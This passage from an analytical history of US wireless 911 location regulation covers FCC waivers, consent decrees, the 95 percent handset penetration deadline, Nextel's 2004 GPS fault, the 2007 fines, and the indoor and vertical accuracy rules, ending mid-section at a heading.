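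The FCC rejected these objections two years later in *Petitions for Reconsideration of Phase II Waivers and Compliance Plans* (2003). It explained that a referral only opened the matter for possible investigation, in which the carrier could show that its suppliers had been unable to deliver despite its documented efforts. This position was milder than the 2001 wording suggested. The FCC also pointed out that the carriers had proposed the dates themselves, and it argued that, as large customers, they could influence their suppliers.

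Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy had doubted this influence when she voted for the orders, which Chairman Michael Powell also supported. She wrote in *Separate Statement of Chairman Michael Powell* (Powell and Abernathy, 2001) that American carriers made up only a fraction of a world market in which no other country required location for emergency calls. Her argument fits GSM better than CDMA, for which Qualcomm already had chipsets with GPS.

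### The consent decrees

Three carriers settled with the FCC through consent decrees. In a consent decree, the carrier pays a sum and accepts a binding schedule, and the FCC ends its investigation.

| Date | Carrier and network | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | Cingular, TDMA | $100,000 |
| June 2002 | AT&T Wireless, TDMA | $100,000 |
| October 2002 | AT&T Wireless, GSM | $2 million |
| June 2003 | Cingular, GSM | $675,000 |
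| July 2003 | T-Mobile (formerly VoiceStream), GSM | $1.1 million |

The FCC (2002) announced the first of these as a "voluntary contribution" to the Treasury. It used the same words 13 months later for Cingular's second payment (FCC, 2003) and in July 2003 for T-Mobile's (FCC, 2003).

AT&T's GSM case was the most serious. The FCC had granted the waiver believing that AT&T had not yet started GSM service. AT&T then sold GSM phones without E-OTD. In May 2002, the FCC proposed a fine of $2.2 million (FCC 2002). According to Urgent Communications' *FCC wants to fine AT&T Wireless $2.2 million for wireless E9-1-1 violations*, $500,000 of this was for failing to start selling location-capable phones by October 2001, after AT&T had told the agency that it did not need a waiver of that date. The FCC also objected that AT&T had not updated its waiver request when its circumstances changed.

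AT&T disputed the charges but settled in October. It promised to equip 1,000 GSM cell sites by the end of January 2003 and 8,000 by the end of June 2004, RCR Wireless reported. If it missed a deadline, it would have to pay at least $450,000 more, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC voids AT&T Wireless' $2 million fine but gets the money anyway*.

The five payments total just under $4 million, a small sum compared with the cost of complying. At United States Cellular's estimate of about $36,000 per site, equipping 1,000 cell sites would cost $36 million. At 6 percent interest, delaying that expense for a year would save a carrier about $2.2 million, more than any of these payments. The binding schedules probably mattered more, because a carrier that kept delaying would face further payments. The schedules had some effect. Cingular asked the FCC to change its first TDMA deadlines, but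 the FCC's *Order* (2003) found that the company had met the requirement to have Phase II working at 2,000 cell sites by the end of 2002.

### T-Mobile's late Phase I requests

In May 2002, T-Mobile told FCC staff that it was also behind on Phase I, the simpler requirement to send the caller's number and the cell site. It had never asked for a waiver for it.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2003) proposed fining T-Mobile $1.25 million. T-Mobile had left 531 requests from call centres unmet for more than six months. The FCC excluded 50 in areas where T-Mobile had no coverage, which left 481. Denver had made its request in June 1997.

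T-Mobile had since completed 120 of the 481 requests. It said that the call centres were not ready in another 170 cases, mostly because the local telephone company had not activated the necessary connection. It accepted that the remaining 191 requests were valid but blamed some of the delays on contracts, missing lines and disputes over how to send the data. The FCC found the explanations "sketchy and conclusory". It did not have to decide who had caused each delay, because T-Mobile admitted responsibility for some of them.

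The proposed fine came to about $2,600 per late request. The law allowed up to $1.2 million for each continuing violation, but the FCC gave T-Mobile credit for reporting itself. The agency also wrote that fines on large companies had to be too high to become an affordable cost of doing business. T-Mobile's revenue in 2001 was $3.99 billion, so the proposed fine probably did not meet that standard.

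### What Hatfield found

The FCC commissioned Dale Hatfield, who had run its engineering office until 2000, to find out what was holding up wireless 911. His 2002 report found that the technology for locating phones was only part of the problem. Carriers, suppliers, local telephone companies and call centres depended on each other's work, but nobody was in charge of coordinating them. Carriers had to connect to an outdated landline 911 system, and they disagreed with local telephone companies about who should pay for the links. Many call centres also lacked the money or trained staff to use the location data. Hatfield recommended a national 911 office to coordinate the work.

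T-Mobile's figures partly support him. Even if the FCC was right to distrust the details, local telephone companies and unprepared call centres had plainly delayed some Phase I requests. Demand for Phase II was also low at first. By 11 September 2001, Verizon had received only 90 requests for it, although the country had thousands of call centres.

The waivers did limited immediate harm because dispatchers in most places could not yet have used the positions. However, the phones sold without location capability would stay in use for years.

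### Three tiers of carriers

In July 2002 the FCC sorted carriers by size and gave the smaller ones more time.

| Tier | Carriers | Start of Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| I | The six nationwide carriers | 1 October 2001, or the dates in their own plans |
| II | Other carriers with more than 500,000 subscribers at the end of 2001 | 1 March 2003 |
| III | All smaller carriers | 1 September 2003 |

The FCC stayed its own deadlines for smaller carriers. It reasoned that suppliers served their largest customers first, so smaller carriers had to wait for equipment and often had to use whatever the large ones chose. For example, four manufacturers had told United States Cellular that they would make TDMA phones with A-GPS. They dropped these plans when AT&T and Cingular decided to leave TDMA, and United States Cellular began replacing its whole network with CDMA.

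Nextel complained that the stay created two classes of carrier. The FCC answered that the difference reflected the smaller carriers' weaker position in the market, and that their final deadline was still the end of 2005. The answer was reasonable, although the stay also covered carriers that had never requested a waiver or shown that they had tried to comply.

Many Tier III carriers asked for still more time. In a report to Congress, the FCC (2005) counted 184 requests from them, of which it had granted 175 at least in part:

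- The July 2002 stay covered 99 requests.
- A second stay, in October 2003, granted another 44.
- An order of 22 March 2005 granted 32 in whole or in part, and denied or dismissed eight.
- The FCC had also denied a joint request in November 2003 to relax the accuracy standard for 12 small carriers.

The waiver requests in the March 2005 order had been pending for an average of 461 days. By then, only ten of about 390 Tier III carriers were known to be providing Phase II to any call centre.

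Congress made waivers easier for Tier III carriers in the ENHANCE 911 Act of December 2004. If one of these carriers asks for relief from the 95 percent requirement, the FCC must decide within 100 days, and it must grant the request if strict enforcement would reduce consumers' access to emergency services. This could happen if customers had to give up old phones that still worked in places where the new ones had no signal. The carrier does not have to show a clear path to full compliance under this test. Congress had accepted that the rule could make some rural callers less safe, a possibility the FCC's own test did not directly address.

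### Whether the waivers saved the rule or weakened it

Abernathy defended the waivers by arguing that the FCC had demanded a technology before there was a market for it, and without firm evidence of when it would be ready. Refusing the requests would not have produced any phones, and it might have led carriers to change technology again or challenge the rule in court. Powell and Abernathy noted that the FCC could not point to any law requiring Phase II if the rule were challenged.

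Sprint's record is the best evidence for this view. Sprint sold its first location-capable phone on 1 October 2001, and by the end of March 2003 it had sold more than 8.8 million GPS phones in 15 models. It subsidised these phones so that they could compete with cheaper ones. Sprint and Verizon also went beyond the rule by agreeing to upgrade their switches without waiting for requests from call centres. Public safety groups also accepted firm schedules as a remedy. The presidents of APCO and NENA supported the plan that AT&T had to follow after its settlement, according to Police Magazine's *FCC Pushes for National E-911 Wireless Carrier* (2002).

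But Sprint's record also counts against the waivers, because it shows that a large carrier could meet the first deadline. Commissioner Michael Copps dissented from the Nextel and Verizon orders, arguing that neither request showed a clear path to full compliance or came as close to compliance as possible. He expected more waiver requests, more "finger pointing" and slow progress. Nextel's new deadline for putting location capability in all new phones was only four months earlier than the date manufacturers had proposed in 2000, which the FCC had rejected as too late.

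When the FCC first offered to consider waivers, public safety officials argued against an extension, according to RCR Wireless' *Public Safety Argues Against E911 Extension*. In 2001, the trade press described the FCC's new waiver orders as a postponement of the October deadline, for example in Urgent Communications' *FCC grants E9-1-1 waiver requests, allows carriers delayed implementation*.

In December 2002, Sprint asked for six more months before all the new phones it activated had to be location-capable. Phone sales had fallen unexpectedly, so Sprint and its dealers still had models without GPS in stock. Sprint also argued that it should not have to meet a stricter date than Verizon and Nextel just because it had been faster. APCO did not oppose the request but urged caution, because Sprint had enough GPS phones and only needed time to sell the others. The FCC granted the extension,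 partly because Sprint had already stopped buying phones without GPS. By March 2003, 80 percent of the new phones Sprint activated were location-capable.

Sprint's complaint pointed to a flaw in how the FCC set the dates. The agency based each schedule largely on what the carrier said it could do, so a carrier that promised less got more time. The reports and referrals made it harder for carriers to break their commitments, but gave them little reason to commit to more at the start.

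The waivers worked best where suppliers already had a product and the carrier mainly needed time to sell it. Sprint and Verizon used theirs to bring GPS phones to market, while the GSM carriers lost about two years waiting for E-OTD. In both cases the FCC moved only the intermediate dates. It was firmer about the end-of-2005 deadline, and its list of enforcement actions includes fines proposed in August 2007 for Sprint Nextel, Alltel and United States Cellular.

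## The 95 percent requirement and the phones already in use

The quotas for new phones did not help subscribers who kept their old ones, so the FCC added a penetration requirement. By 31 December 2005, 95 percent of all the phones a carrier's subscribers were using (the installed base) had to be location-capable.

### From reasonable efforts to a fixed share

In 1999 the FCC expected location-capable phones to spread mainly as customers replaced their old phones, but it did not want to rely on this alone. The FCC's *Joint Petition of CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association* (2007) quotes the 1999 order, which told carriers to take additional steps to reach the safety goals within a reasonable period "regardless of normal handset churn". Churn here means customers replacing their phones, rather than its usual meaning of customers leaving a carrier and new ones joining. The order suggested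 lower rates for customers with location-capable phones, rebates, generous trade-in allowances, and exchanging or refitting old phones.

At first, carriers only had to make reasonable efforts towards 100 percent. In September 2000 the FCC replaced this with the 95 percent requirement and a fixed date. A percentage is easier to enforce than reasonable efforts, because a carrier can claim to have tried after sending its customers a few letters. Setting it at 95 also left some room for customers who refused to change. The FCC later defended the firm date by saying that carriers, suppliers, call centres and consumers needed to know when Phase II would be fully in place.

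The 95 percent requirement also made carriers responsible for their customers' decisions. A carrier could stop selling old models, but the rule did not require subscribers to give theirs up.

### How quickly old phones had to disappear

Suppose customers replace a share r of the remaining old phones each month. After m months, the share still in use is:

(1 − r)ᵐ

The general rule gave carriers 36 months between the 100 percent quota for new digital phones, at the end of 2002, and the deadline for 95 percent penetration. If all phones were old at the start and carriers' customers replaced a fraction r of their phones each month, the fraction of old phones left, (1 − r)³⁶, had to fall to 0.05. That requires r to be about 8 percent, which means a phone stays in use for about a year on average.

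| Old phones replaced each month | Still in use after 36 months | Time until 5 percent remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 48 percent | 12.4 years |
| 3 percent | 33 percent | 8.2 years |
| 5 percent | 16 percent | 4.9 years |
| 8 percent | 5 percent | 3 years |

The real task was easier for two reasons. Carriers had already sold some location-capable phones before the end of 2002, and new subscribers who bought new phones added to the total without adding old ones. If s is the share of old phones at the start and g is the growth in subscribers over the period, the share of old phones at the end is:

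s × (1 − r)ᵐ / (1 + g)

For example, a carrier might start with old phones in 60 percent of its base and then grow by 30 percent in three years. At 3 percent a month, old phones would still make up about 15 percent of the total at the deadline. The carrier would need a rate of about 6 percent a month to comply.

These formulas are still too optimistic because they assume that all customers are equally likely to replace their phones. In practice, some customers replace their phones sooner than others, so the old phones still in use increasingly belong to people who rarely change. Suppose 80 percent of old phones belong to customers who replace them at a rate of 8 percent a month, and the other 20 percent to customers who do so at 1 percent a month. After 36 months, 18 percent of the old phones remain, and more than three-quarters of those belong to the slower group. If everyone had kept replacing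 phones at the initial average rate of 6.6 percent a month, only 9 percent would remain.

A carrier's share of location-capable phones also rises, without any effort on its part, when customers with old phones leave and new subscribers buy location-capable ones. A carrier with loyal customers has to persuade them to change phones instead. Sprint Nextel, formed by a merger in August 2005, complained that the deadline assumed more turnover than it had experienced. It attributed its low turnover to better service, according to the FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007). The complaint had some merit, although the FCC had told carriers in 1999 not to count on turnover.

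### Nextel's late phones

Nextel's network used the iDEN radio standard, and only Motorola made phones for it. The first location-capable iDEN phones appeared about a year after Sprint's first CDMA models. Nextel's 2001 waiver postponed its quotas for new phones but not the 2005 deadline for making 95 percent of the phones in use on its network location-capable. All its new phones had to be location-capable by 1 December 2004, which left only 13 months before the 95 percent deadline.

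If half of Nextel's customers still had old phones at the start of those 13 months, and the number of customers stayed the same, Nextel would have had to remove about 16 percent of the remaining old phones every month. The FCC knew in 2001 that the schedule would require rapid replacement. Nextel said that new features would encourage customers to upgrade, and that turnover and growth would bring it the rest of the way to 95 percent. The FCC accepted the plan but warned that the deadline would still apply if these forecasts were wrong.

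### The fault of 18 July 2004

On 18 July 2004, a hidden software fault disabled GPS in about 4.7 million Nextel phones. The fault affected almost every location-capable model. Two models escaped it but needed new software to work with the network changes Nextel made to restore the others, and Nextel's share of working location-capable phones fell to zero.

Within six days, Nextel changed its network so that the faulty phones could at least provide Phase I information. It also warned the affected call centres. Each phone needed corrected software to restore GPS, so Nextel sent free repair kits to 2.14 million customers, wrote to every affected customer at least twice, and offered free repairs at its shops and dealers.

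A year later, about 3.5 million active customers still had faulty phones. Nextel also offered some large customer groups free replacements for 37,000 phones, but they asked for only 3,095, or about 8 percent. The fault did not stop people from making calls, so they had little reason to spend time on a repair that would help only in an emergency. The company said customers also disliked re-entering their speed-dial numbers, learning new features and losing the use of accessories they had bought. Many of Nextel's customers were businesses and government bodies, which replaced phones less often than individuals did.

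Nextel Partners, a separate company that sold service under the Nextel name in mid-sized and rural markets, had the same trouble. It mailed more than 389,000 repair kits and reported repairing about 295,000 phones, while over 200,000 remained faulty, according to the FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Nextel Partners, Inc* (2007). The repaired total appears to include about 170,000 phones in the company's stock, which would leave only about 125,000 repaired phones that customers were using.

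Motorola proposed counting every faulty phone as compliant, repaired or not, because the phone contained the necessary hardware and its owner could easily repair it. The public safety group NENA disagreed, noting that these phones made up about 40 percent of the Nextel Partners phones that could not report a location. NENA had the better argument, because a GPS chip that cannot send a position is useless to a dispatcher, and Nextel's experience showed that most owners would not promptly make even a free repair.

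### Why the fault did not excuse Nextel

In July 2005, shortly before the merger, Nextel told the FCC that it would miss the deadline. RCR Wireless' *Nextel tells FCC it cannot meet E-911 handset deadline* (2005) reported that Nextel expected the merged company to reach 80 to 85 percent by the end of the year. It did not expect 95 percent until the end of 2007. The FCC called this unacceptable but approved the merger and reminded the companies that the deadline still applied. Sprint Nextel then formally asked for two more years.

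| Date | Location-capable phones at Sprint Nextel | Estimate without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | 81.3 percent | 88 percent |
| 31 May 2006 | Over 86 percent | Over 91 percent |
| January 2007 | About 94.7 percent | |

The FCC agreed that nobody could have foreseen the fault and praised Sprint Nextel's first response. But it refused the waiver because the company admitted that it would have reached only 88 percent even without the fault. By that estimate, the fault caused about half of the 13.7-point shortfall, and slow replacement of phones caused the rest.

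The agency also found Sprint Nextel's efforts to replace old phones too weak. The company advertised GPS as a navigation feature and didn't mention 911. Customers who wanted a discounted phone generally had to sign a new two-year contract. Much smaller carriers had offered better terms. Great Lakes of Iowa called each customer on its older networks to offer a free location-capable phone and a month of free service. A Puerto Rican carrier let customers choose between two free phones and shortened the new contract to one year.

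These examples show that Sprint Nextel could have done more, but they are weaker evidence that it could have reached 95 percent on time. A carrier with a few thousand old phones to replace can call every owner more easily than one with millions. The FCC also pointed out that carriers had persuaded customers to change phones when the carriers moved to new network technologies, but those customers had a stronger reason to cooperate, since their old phones would eventually stop working.

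Sprint had expected its own CDMA customers to reach 95 percent by the deadline. No major carrier with a handset-based solution complied on time, and the FCC noted that, without the merger, Sprint would have been the only one to do so. The FCC counted this in the company's favour when it referred the case for enforcement.

After the deadline, the share of Sprint Nextel phones without working location fell unevenly. It dropped from 18.7 percent to about 14 percent in the first five months of 2006, or almost 6 percent a month, and then by an average of about 11 percent a month to reach 5.3 percent by January 2007. The company may have improved its campaign, but some of the faster decline could come from how it counted. The January figure came from a statistical study, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC fines Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular over E911*.

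### The petition to suspend the deadline

Nextel's fault was unusual, but other carriers also had difficulty getting satisfied customers to replace their phones. On 30 June 2005, the trade association CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association asked the FCC to suspend the requirement for any carrier that had made all its new digital phones location-capable. The suspension would last until customers had voluntarily replaced enough phones. APCO replied that this would be "tantamount to a repeal", and the FCC agreed. The petition set no new deadline and would have required no further effort from carriers.

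The associations said that turnover was lower than the FCC had expected. The FCC answered that carriers therefore had to offer better incentives. Kansas 911, an association in that state, said its members had seen no effort by carriers to tell customers why they needed new phones. US Cellular admitted that its marketing had focused on new features and barely mentioned 911, so it could not know how many customers would have responded to a safety message.

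The petition named unprepared call centres as the main obstacle, because people would not bother to get a phone whose location data their local call centre could not use. The FCC repeated that the handset deadlines did not depend on call centres, and that a location-capable phone could help its owner when travelling. The associations agreed about travel but replied that people choose a phone mainly for where they live.

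The evidence on this question was limited. NENA found no correlation between call centres' readiness and the share of location-capable phones in their areas. US Cellular reported a "very high correlation". Its evidence was that over 30 percent of its customers with old phones lived in markets where fewer than a third of call centres had upgraded. But nobody could tell whether 30 percent was unusual without knowing what share of its other customers lived in those markets.

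The case for rural customers with powerful analogue phones was stronger. These phones transmitted at three watts and could reach a cell site from places where a digital phone had no signal. In those places, a 911 call without an exact position is much better than no call. SouthernLINC, another carrier with high-power phones, said that utilities, government bodies and public safety workers relied on them in remote areas.

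The FCC did not dispute this but wanted to judge each carrier's case separately. Small carriers could already seek relief under the ENHANCE 911 Act, while larger ones had to meet the ordinary waiver test. US Cellular failed in part because it did not say how many customers depended on analogue phones or whether it could extend its digital coverage. Two small carriers planned to sell a more powerful digital phone, along with external antennas and signal boosters. Reviewing carriers separately was reasonable, because a general suspension would also have covered city customers who simply liked their old phones.

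As an alternative, the petition listed seven grounds for a waiver, including a share of at least 85 percent at the deadline. The FCC refused to count 85 percent as "substantial compliance", because that would have left another 10 percent of a carrier's customers without accurate location. It thought the importance of the other grounds would vary from case to case, and preferred to judge each carrier's efforts as a whole.

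The FCC had six months to answer the petition before the deadline, but it did not vote until May 2006 and did not release its decision until 5 January 2007, more than a year after the deadline. If it had refused earlier, carriers would have known that they needed to spend more on replacing phones while they still had time to do so.

### Refusals with and without enforcement

The FCC released its decisions on several carriers on the same day. The percentages for the end of 2005 come from its orders, except Alltel's, which comes from press reports.

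| Carrier | Location-capable at the end of 2005 | Later figure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextel Partners | 74.2 percent | 80.2 percent in April 2006 | Refused; referred for enforcement |
| Sprint Nextel | 81.3 percent | Over 86 percent in May 2006 | Refused; referred for enforcement |
| Alltel | 84 percent | 95 percent by June 2007 | Refused; referred for enforcement |
| US Cellular | At least 85 percent, by its own estimate | 91.48 percent in March 2006 | Refused; referred for enforcement |
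| Qwest | 91.2 percent | 92.8 percent in February 2006 | Refused; no enforcement |
| Leap | About 92 percent | 94.8 percent in April 2006 | Refused; no enforcement |

Nextel Partners argued that it deserved the more lenient treatment available to small carriers. It had 515,900 subscribers at the end of 2001, just over Congress's limit of 500,000. It also complained that Sprint Nextel could raise its average by including Sprint's customers, which Nextel Partners could not do. The FCC replied that it had treated Nextel and Nextel Partners alike since 2001, at their request, and that it could not change Congress's limit.

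US Cellular's case exposed a problem with counting the location-capable phones already in use. On 29 December 2005, two days before the deadline, the carrier asked for six more months and said it might need longer. The FCC's *Request for a Limited Waiver of United States Cellular Corporation* (2007) found it inexplicable that the carrier still did not know whether about 7 percent of its subscribers had location-capable phones. US Cellular had recently discovered that more than 250,000 phones it had classed as unidentified did not comply. It later used a supplier's database to identify about 200,000 others.

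The company's reported share therefore rose partly because people changed phones and partly because the company learned which phones they had. Kirby (2007), in *Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular E911 Cases Referred to FCC's Enforcement Bureau*, reported that the share reached 94.84 percent among the company's "core" subscribers in October 2006. That figure is not directly comparable with the 95 percent requirement, which covers all subscribers.

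The deadline eventually led US Cellular to launch a campaign about the 911 requirement in early 2006, aimed only at customers with old or unidentified phones. The carrier was prepared to redirect their calls to staff who would offer them a new phone. NENA questioned why the campaign was only then beginning, and the FCC faulted the carrier for waiting until after the deadline.

Leap and Qwest also failed the waiver test, but the FCC took no enforcement action because both were close to 95 percent and expected to reach it soon. The FCC's *Petition for Limited Waiver and Brief Extension of Leap Wireless International, Inc* (2007) still required progress reports. The FCC also took no action against Dobson Cellular, some of whose customers did not want to exchange CDMA phones for GSM ones, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC could fine Sprint Nextel, others for failing to meet E-911 mandate*.

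The FCC had refused to accept any automatic pass mark below 95 percent, but it tolerated 91 or 92 percent from carriers that seemed to be making progress. US Cellular reached a similar level only three months after the deadline, but it had filed late and promised no firm date. This approach was sensible, but it gave carriers little warning of how large a shortfall would bring a penalty.

### The fines of August 2007

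On 30 August 2007 the FCC proposed fines for three carriers. Its enforcement index lists $1 million for Alltel and about $1.325 million for Sprint Nextel, and RCR Wireless reported $500,000 for US Cellular. Press reports sometimes differed from official figures. Channel Futures' *Sprint, Alltel, U.S. Cellular Fined for Not Meeting E911 Deadline* put Sprint's share at the deadline at 84 percent instead of 81.3. Its headline also described the fines as final, although the carriers still had 30 days to pay or appeal.

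By then, Alltel and US Cellular had reached 95 percent, but the FCC found that Sprint Nextel still had not, according to Phone Scoop's *FCC Proposes Fines For E911 Failure* (2007). Sprint Nextel argued that the Motorola fault had forced it to do more than any other carrier. The FCC did not separately fine Nextel Partners, which Sprint Nextel had bought in June 2006.

The fines were small for companies of this size, though Martin called them "significant and appropriate" in *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin*. Alltel had nearly $8 billion in revenue in 2007 and about 12 million customers, according to an FCC consent decree in another case. Its $1 million fine was little more than an hour's revenue.

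The fines were even smaller compared with the cost of replacing phones. Alltel had 12 million customers, so its 11-point shortfall would equal about 1.3 million phones, and its fine came to less than 80 cents for each. Nextel Partners had offered some customers discounts of up to $250 on a new phone. The money Alltel paid would have covered only 4,000 discounts of that size, and Sprint Nextel's proposed fine would have covered 5,300. Even a $25 subsidy for each phone in Alltel's shortfall would have cost about $33 million.

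A carrier that waited did not save all of that sum, because it might have subsidised some of the replacements anyway. But many customers would eventually buy new phones without special offers, so delay was still much cheaper than paying them to change by the end of 2005. The law also limited how much the FCC could fine a carrier for the delay. In 2003 the maximum fine for one continuing violation was $1.2 million, and Sprint Nextel's fine was probably close to the limit in force in 2007.

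Alltel paid on 1 October 2007 and then withdrew its challenge to the denial of its waiver request, according to the FCC's *Alltel Corporation Petition for Limited Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Rule* (2008). The FCC's *Wireless 911 and E911 Violations* (2008) lists only proposed fines for Sprint Nextel and US Cellular, with no later order by August 2008. The list does not record payments, and Alltel's entry also shows only a proposed fine, so the other two may well have paid too.

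## Rules for indoor calls and height

Replacing old phones did little for people calling from indoors, where walls and floors weaken satellite signals. The FCC's 2010 accuracy standard excluded indoor calls. In 2015 the agency adopted rules that covered them, including the first requirement to report a caller's height.

### Why outdoor tests no longer described most calls

The number of wireless connections in the United States grew about tenfold after 1996, to nearly 336 million at the end of 2013, according to the FCC's 2015 order. The share of households with only wireless phones rose from 15.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 44 percent in the first half of 2014. By then most 911 calls came from wireless phones, and most wireless calls came from indoors.

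Households that replaced their landlines with mobile phones became harder to find in an emergency, because dispatchers no longer received an address and had to rely on a position that was least reliable at home. APCO told the FCC that carriers located indoor callers less accurately than outdoor ones. San Francisco's emergency department reported the worst problems among adjacent high-rises, where an error of a few dozen metres can put the caller in the wrong building.

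Because carriers tested location accuracy outdoors, a carrier could meet the existing standard in every county and still get the locations of most of its indoor callers wrong. The FCC called this a "regulatory gap".

### The trials of 2012

In June 2012, CSRIC, an FCC advisory council, reported that nobody had objective figures on how well location technologies worked indoors. Its working group, which included carriers, suppliers and public safety officials, then set up an independently run test bed to make trial calls from known points.

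CSRIC's *Indoor Location Test Bed Report* (2013) describes the design of the tests. An outside company ran them, and the participating carriers and vendors shared the common costs. The testers used buildings of different sizes and materials in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. For each technology, they recorded the location error, the time to the first position, the share of calls that produced a position, and the uncertainty the system reported.

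The test buildings were all in the San Francisco Bay Area. GPS World's *Indoor Location Breaking Through* reports that seven vendors signed up but only three finished, with more than 13,000 test calls made from 75 indoor locations. The three were Polaris Wireless, which used fingerprinting; Qualcomm, which combined A-GPS with AFLT; and NextNav, which used its own radio beacons and did best. A presentation by CSRIC (2012) had also listed Boeing, which planned to use Iridium satellites, and CommScope, which planned to detect which of a building's antennas the phone was near.

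The public safety members found the results promising but insufficient. A location that was off by 50 metres could still be useful in suburbs and rural areas, but downtown it was often outside the caller's building. One technology used air-pressure sensors in the phones and measured height to within 2.9 metres, roughly the height of a storey, on 67 percent of calls.

Testers had struggled to get access to buildings, and the public safety members concluded that widespread indoor testing would be impractical. They recommended small test beds and statistical sampling. The FCC later took this approach, so carriers never had to test indoor accuracy county by county.

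### The 2014 proposal and the carriers' plan

In February 2014 the FCC proposed giving carriers two years to start locating 67 percent of indoor 911 calls to within 50 metres. According to a later FCC order, it also proposed that they locate 80 percent of indoor calls to within 3 metres vertically. The aim was to identify the building and floor of most callers. In the longer term, the agency wanted carriers to identify the room or office.

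On 18 November 2014, AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon submitted a different plan with APCO and NENA. Their Roadmap relied on indoor technologies to supply a dispatchable location, meaning a validated street address plus the floor, flat or suite needed to find the caller. Public safety groups had good reason to like this, because responders need to find the caller's door and coordinates do not identify it. Smaller carriers then proposed a similar plan that gave them more time. After other commenters and FCC staff criticised the Roadmap, its parties strengthened some of their commitments.

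The FCC based its rules on the Roadmap's timetable, much as it had adopted most of the Consensus Agreement in 1996. It added coordinates as a fallback in case the addresses did not become available. The rules took effect on 3 April 2015, and the dates below are for nationwide carriers.

| Deadline | Horizontal: dispatchable location or a position within 50 metres | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 40 percent of wireless 911 calls | |
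| April 2018 | 50 percent | Raw air-pressure readings from any phone that can send them |
| August 2018 | | Carriers propose an accuracy limit, based on tests |
| April 2020 | 70 percent | |
| April 2021 | 80 percent | Dispatchable location or height in the 25 largest markets |
| April 2023 | | The same in the 50 largest markets |

The first step was much easier than the FCC's proposal, which would have required carriers to locate 67 percent of indoor calls by about the same time. The last step was harder but came four years later. A position within 50 metres also counted as much as a full address, so a carrier could meet every horizontal deadline without identifying any caller's flat. In the 2012 trials, 50-metre positions in city centres had often missed the building.

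The order also made reported positions easier to interpret by requiring the circle that a carrier sends with each one to have a 90 percent chance of containing the caller. Carriers had previously agreed on about 68 percent.

### The address database

The Roadmap's main project was the National Emergency Address Database (NEAD). A phone inside a building can usually detect several Wi-Fi access points or Bluetooth beacons, each broadcasting its own identifier. The NEAD would match these identifiers to street addresses and floors or flats. When someone dialled 911, the carrier would look up the identifiers the phone had detected and send the address to the call centre. The landline system worked in much the same way, but used the telephone number to look up the address.

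A carrier that chose this method for a market had to ensure that the database held entries equal to at least 25 percent of the market's population. A city of four million people needed one million entries. This target was easy to check, but it did not measure how many callers would benefit, because a carrier could meet it entirely with entries in suburban houses, which would not help anyone calling from an office tower.

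Carriers did not control most of the access points. Many belonged to households and businesses, and cable companies held much of the data on their locations. The cable industry's trade association told the FCC in 2019 that this data was commercially sensitive and that its members feared competitors would misuse it. Verizon complained that outside companies had their own priorities.

In February 2020 the carriers announced that the NEAD had shut down. They blamed testing difficulties and a lack of participation by other companies, according to the FCC's March 2025 notice of proposed rules. The lack of participation was foreseeable, because the carriers again depended on companies the rule didn't cover and had less influence over them than over phone manufacturers. A cable company that competes with the carriers has little to lose by refusing to share its data.

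In July 2020 the FCC required carriers to send a dispatchable location from January 2022 whenever this was technically feasible and cost-effective. APCO asked the FCC to require one for a minimum share of calls, which would have measured the result directly. The FCC refused because it thought the available methods were too early in their development. In 2023 and part of 2024, only about 0.9 percent of the calls that carriers reported had a dispatchable location.

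Verizon had begun to send addresses for some calls made over Wi-Fi and through indoor antenna systems. Wi-Fi calls still relied heavily on an address the customer had registered, which doesn't help if the customer calls from somewhere else.

### Measuring height by air pressure

With few addresses available, height became the main way to tell the floors of a building apart. Many newer phones contain a barometric sensor, which measures air pressure. Near sea level, the pressure falls by one hectopascal for about every 8.3 metres of height. A location system compares the phone's reading with one from a nearby weather station or other reference point at a known height:

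h ≈ h₀ + 8.3 × (p₀ − p)

h and h₀ are the heights of the phone and the reference point in metres, and p and p₀ are the pressures at those heights in hectopascals. If the pressure is 1,013.0 hectopascals at a reference point 10 metres up and 1,008.2 at the phone, the phone is about 40 metres higher, at about 50 metres.

The reference reading has to be recent and local because the weather changes the pressure too. Heating and ventilation can also make the pressure inside a building differ from the pressure outside. The most important error comes from the phone's sensor, which may always read a little high or low. A bias of half a hectopascal moves the estimate by about 4 metres, more than a typical storey. Calibration software running in the background can measure the bias over time and correct for it.

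Wi-Fi can also help determine a phone's height. A system that has the locations of a building's access points can estimate the phone's position from their signals. Some newer phones can measure their distance to an access point, without connecting to it, from the time a signal takes to travel there and back.

### The vertical tests of 2018

The carriers had to test vertical location before proposing a limit, so their trade association, CTIA, set up a new test bed. *Vertical location testing* (Hill, 2021) describes the first round, called Stage Z. Testers used 30 phones of 12 models at 312 points in 48 buildings in Atlanta, San Francisco and Chicago, and collected more than 100,000 positions. They chose Chicago because a large difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures can affect the pressure in a building.

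Only NextNav and Polaris took part in the tests, both with barometric sensors. On 80 percent of calls, NextNav's error was 1.8 metres or less and Polaris's was 4.8 metres or less. The comparison favours NextNav because the testers did not try its technology in Chicago or in rural areas. Polaris had also turned off its background calibration because of how it interpreted the test procedures. According to GPS World's *Polaris Wireless achieves floor level accuracy*, Polaris corrected its sensors only once, outside the test cities. The official report's main conclusion was that background calibration was essential.

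According to NextNav's *Summary of 'Report on Stage Z'* (2020), the company's own results showed a vertical error at the 80th percentile of 1.5 metres in urban areas, 2.0 metres in suburbs and 2.5 metres in dense urban areas, rising to 3.0 metres in the densest parts of Atlanta. Accuracy was therefore lowest where tall buildings were most common. The horizontal error on the same calls was 57.4 metres at the 80th percentile in dense urban areas, so a system could report the correct height but place the caller in the wrong building.

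The testers used only phones released since mid-2016, because older ones could not run the vendors' software. The results therefore show little about how well the technology would work on the older phones that many people still owned.

### From 5 metres to 3

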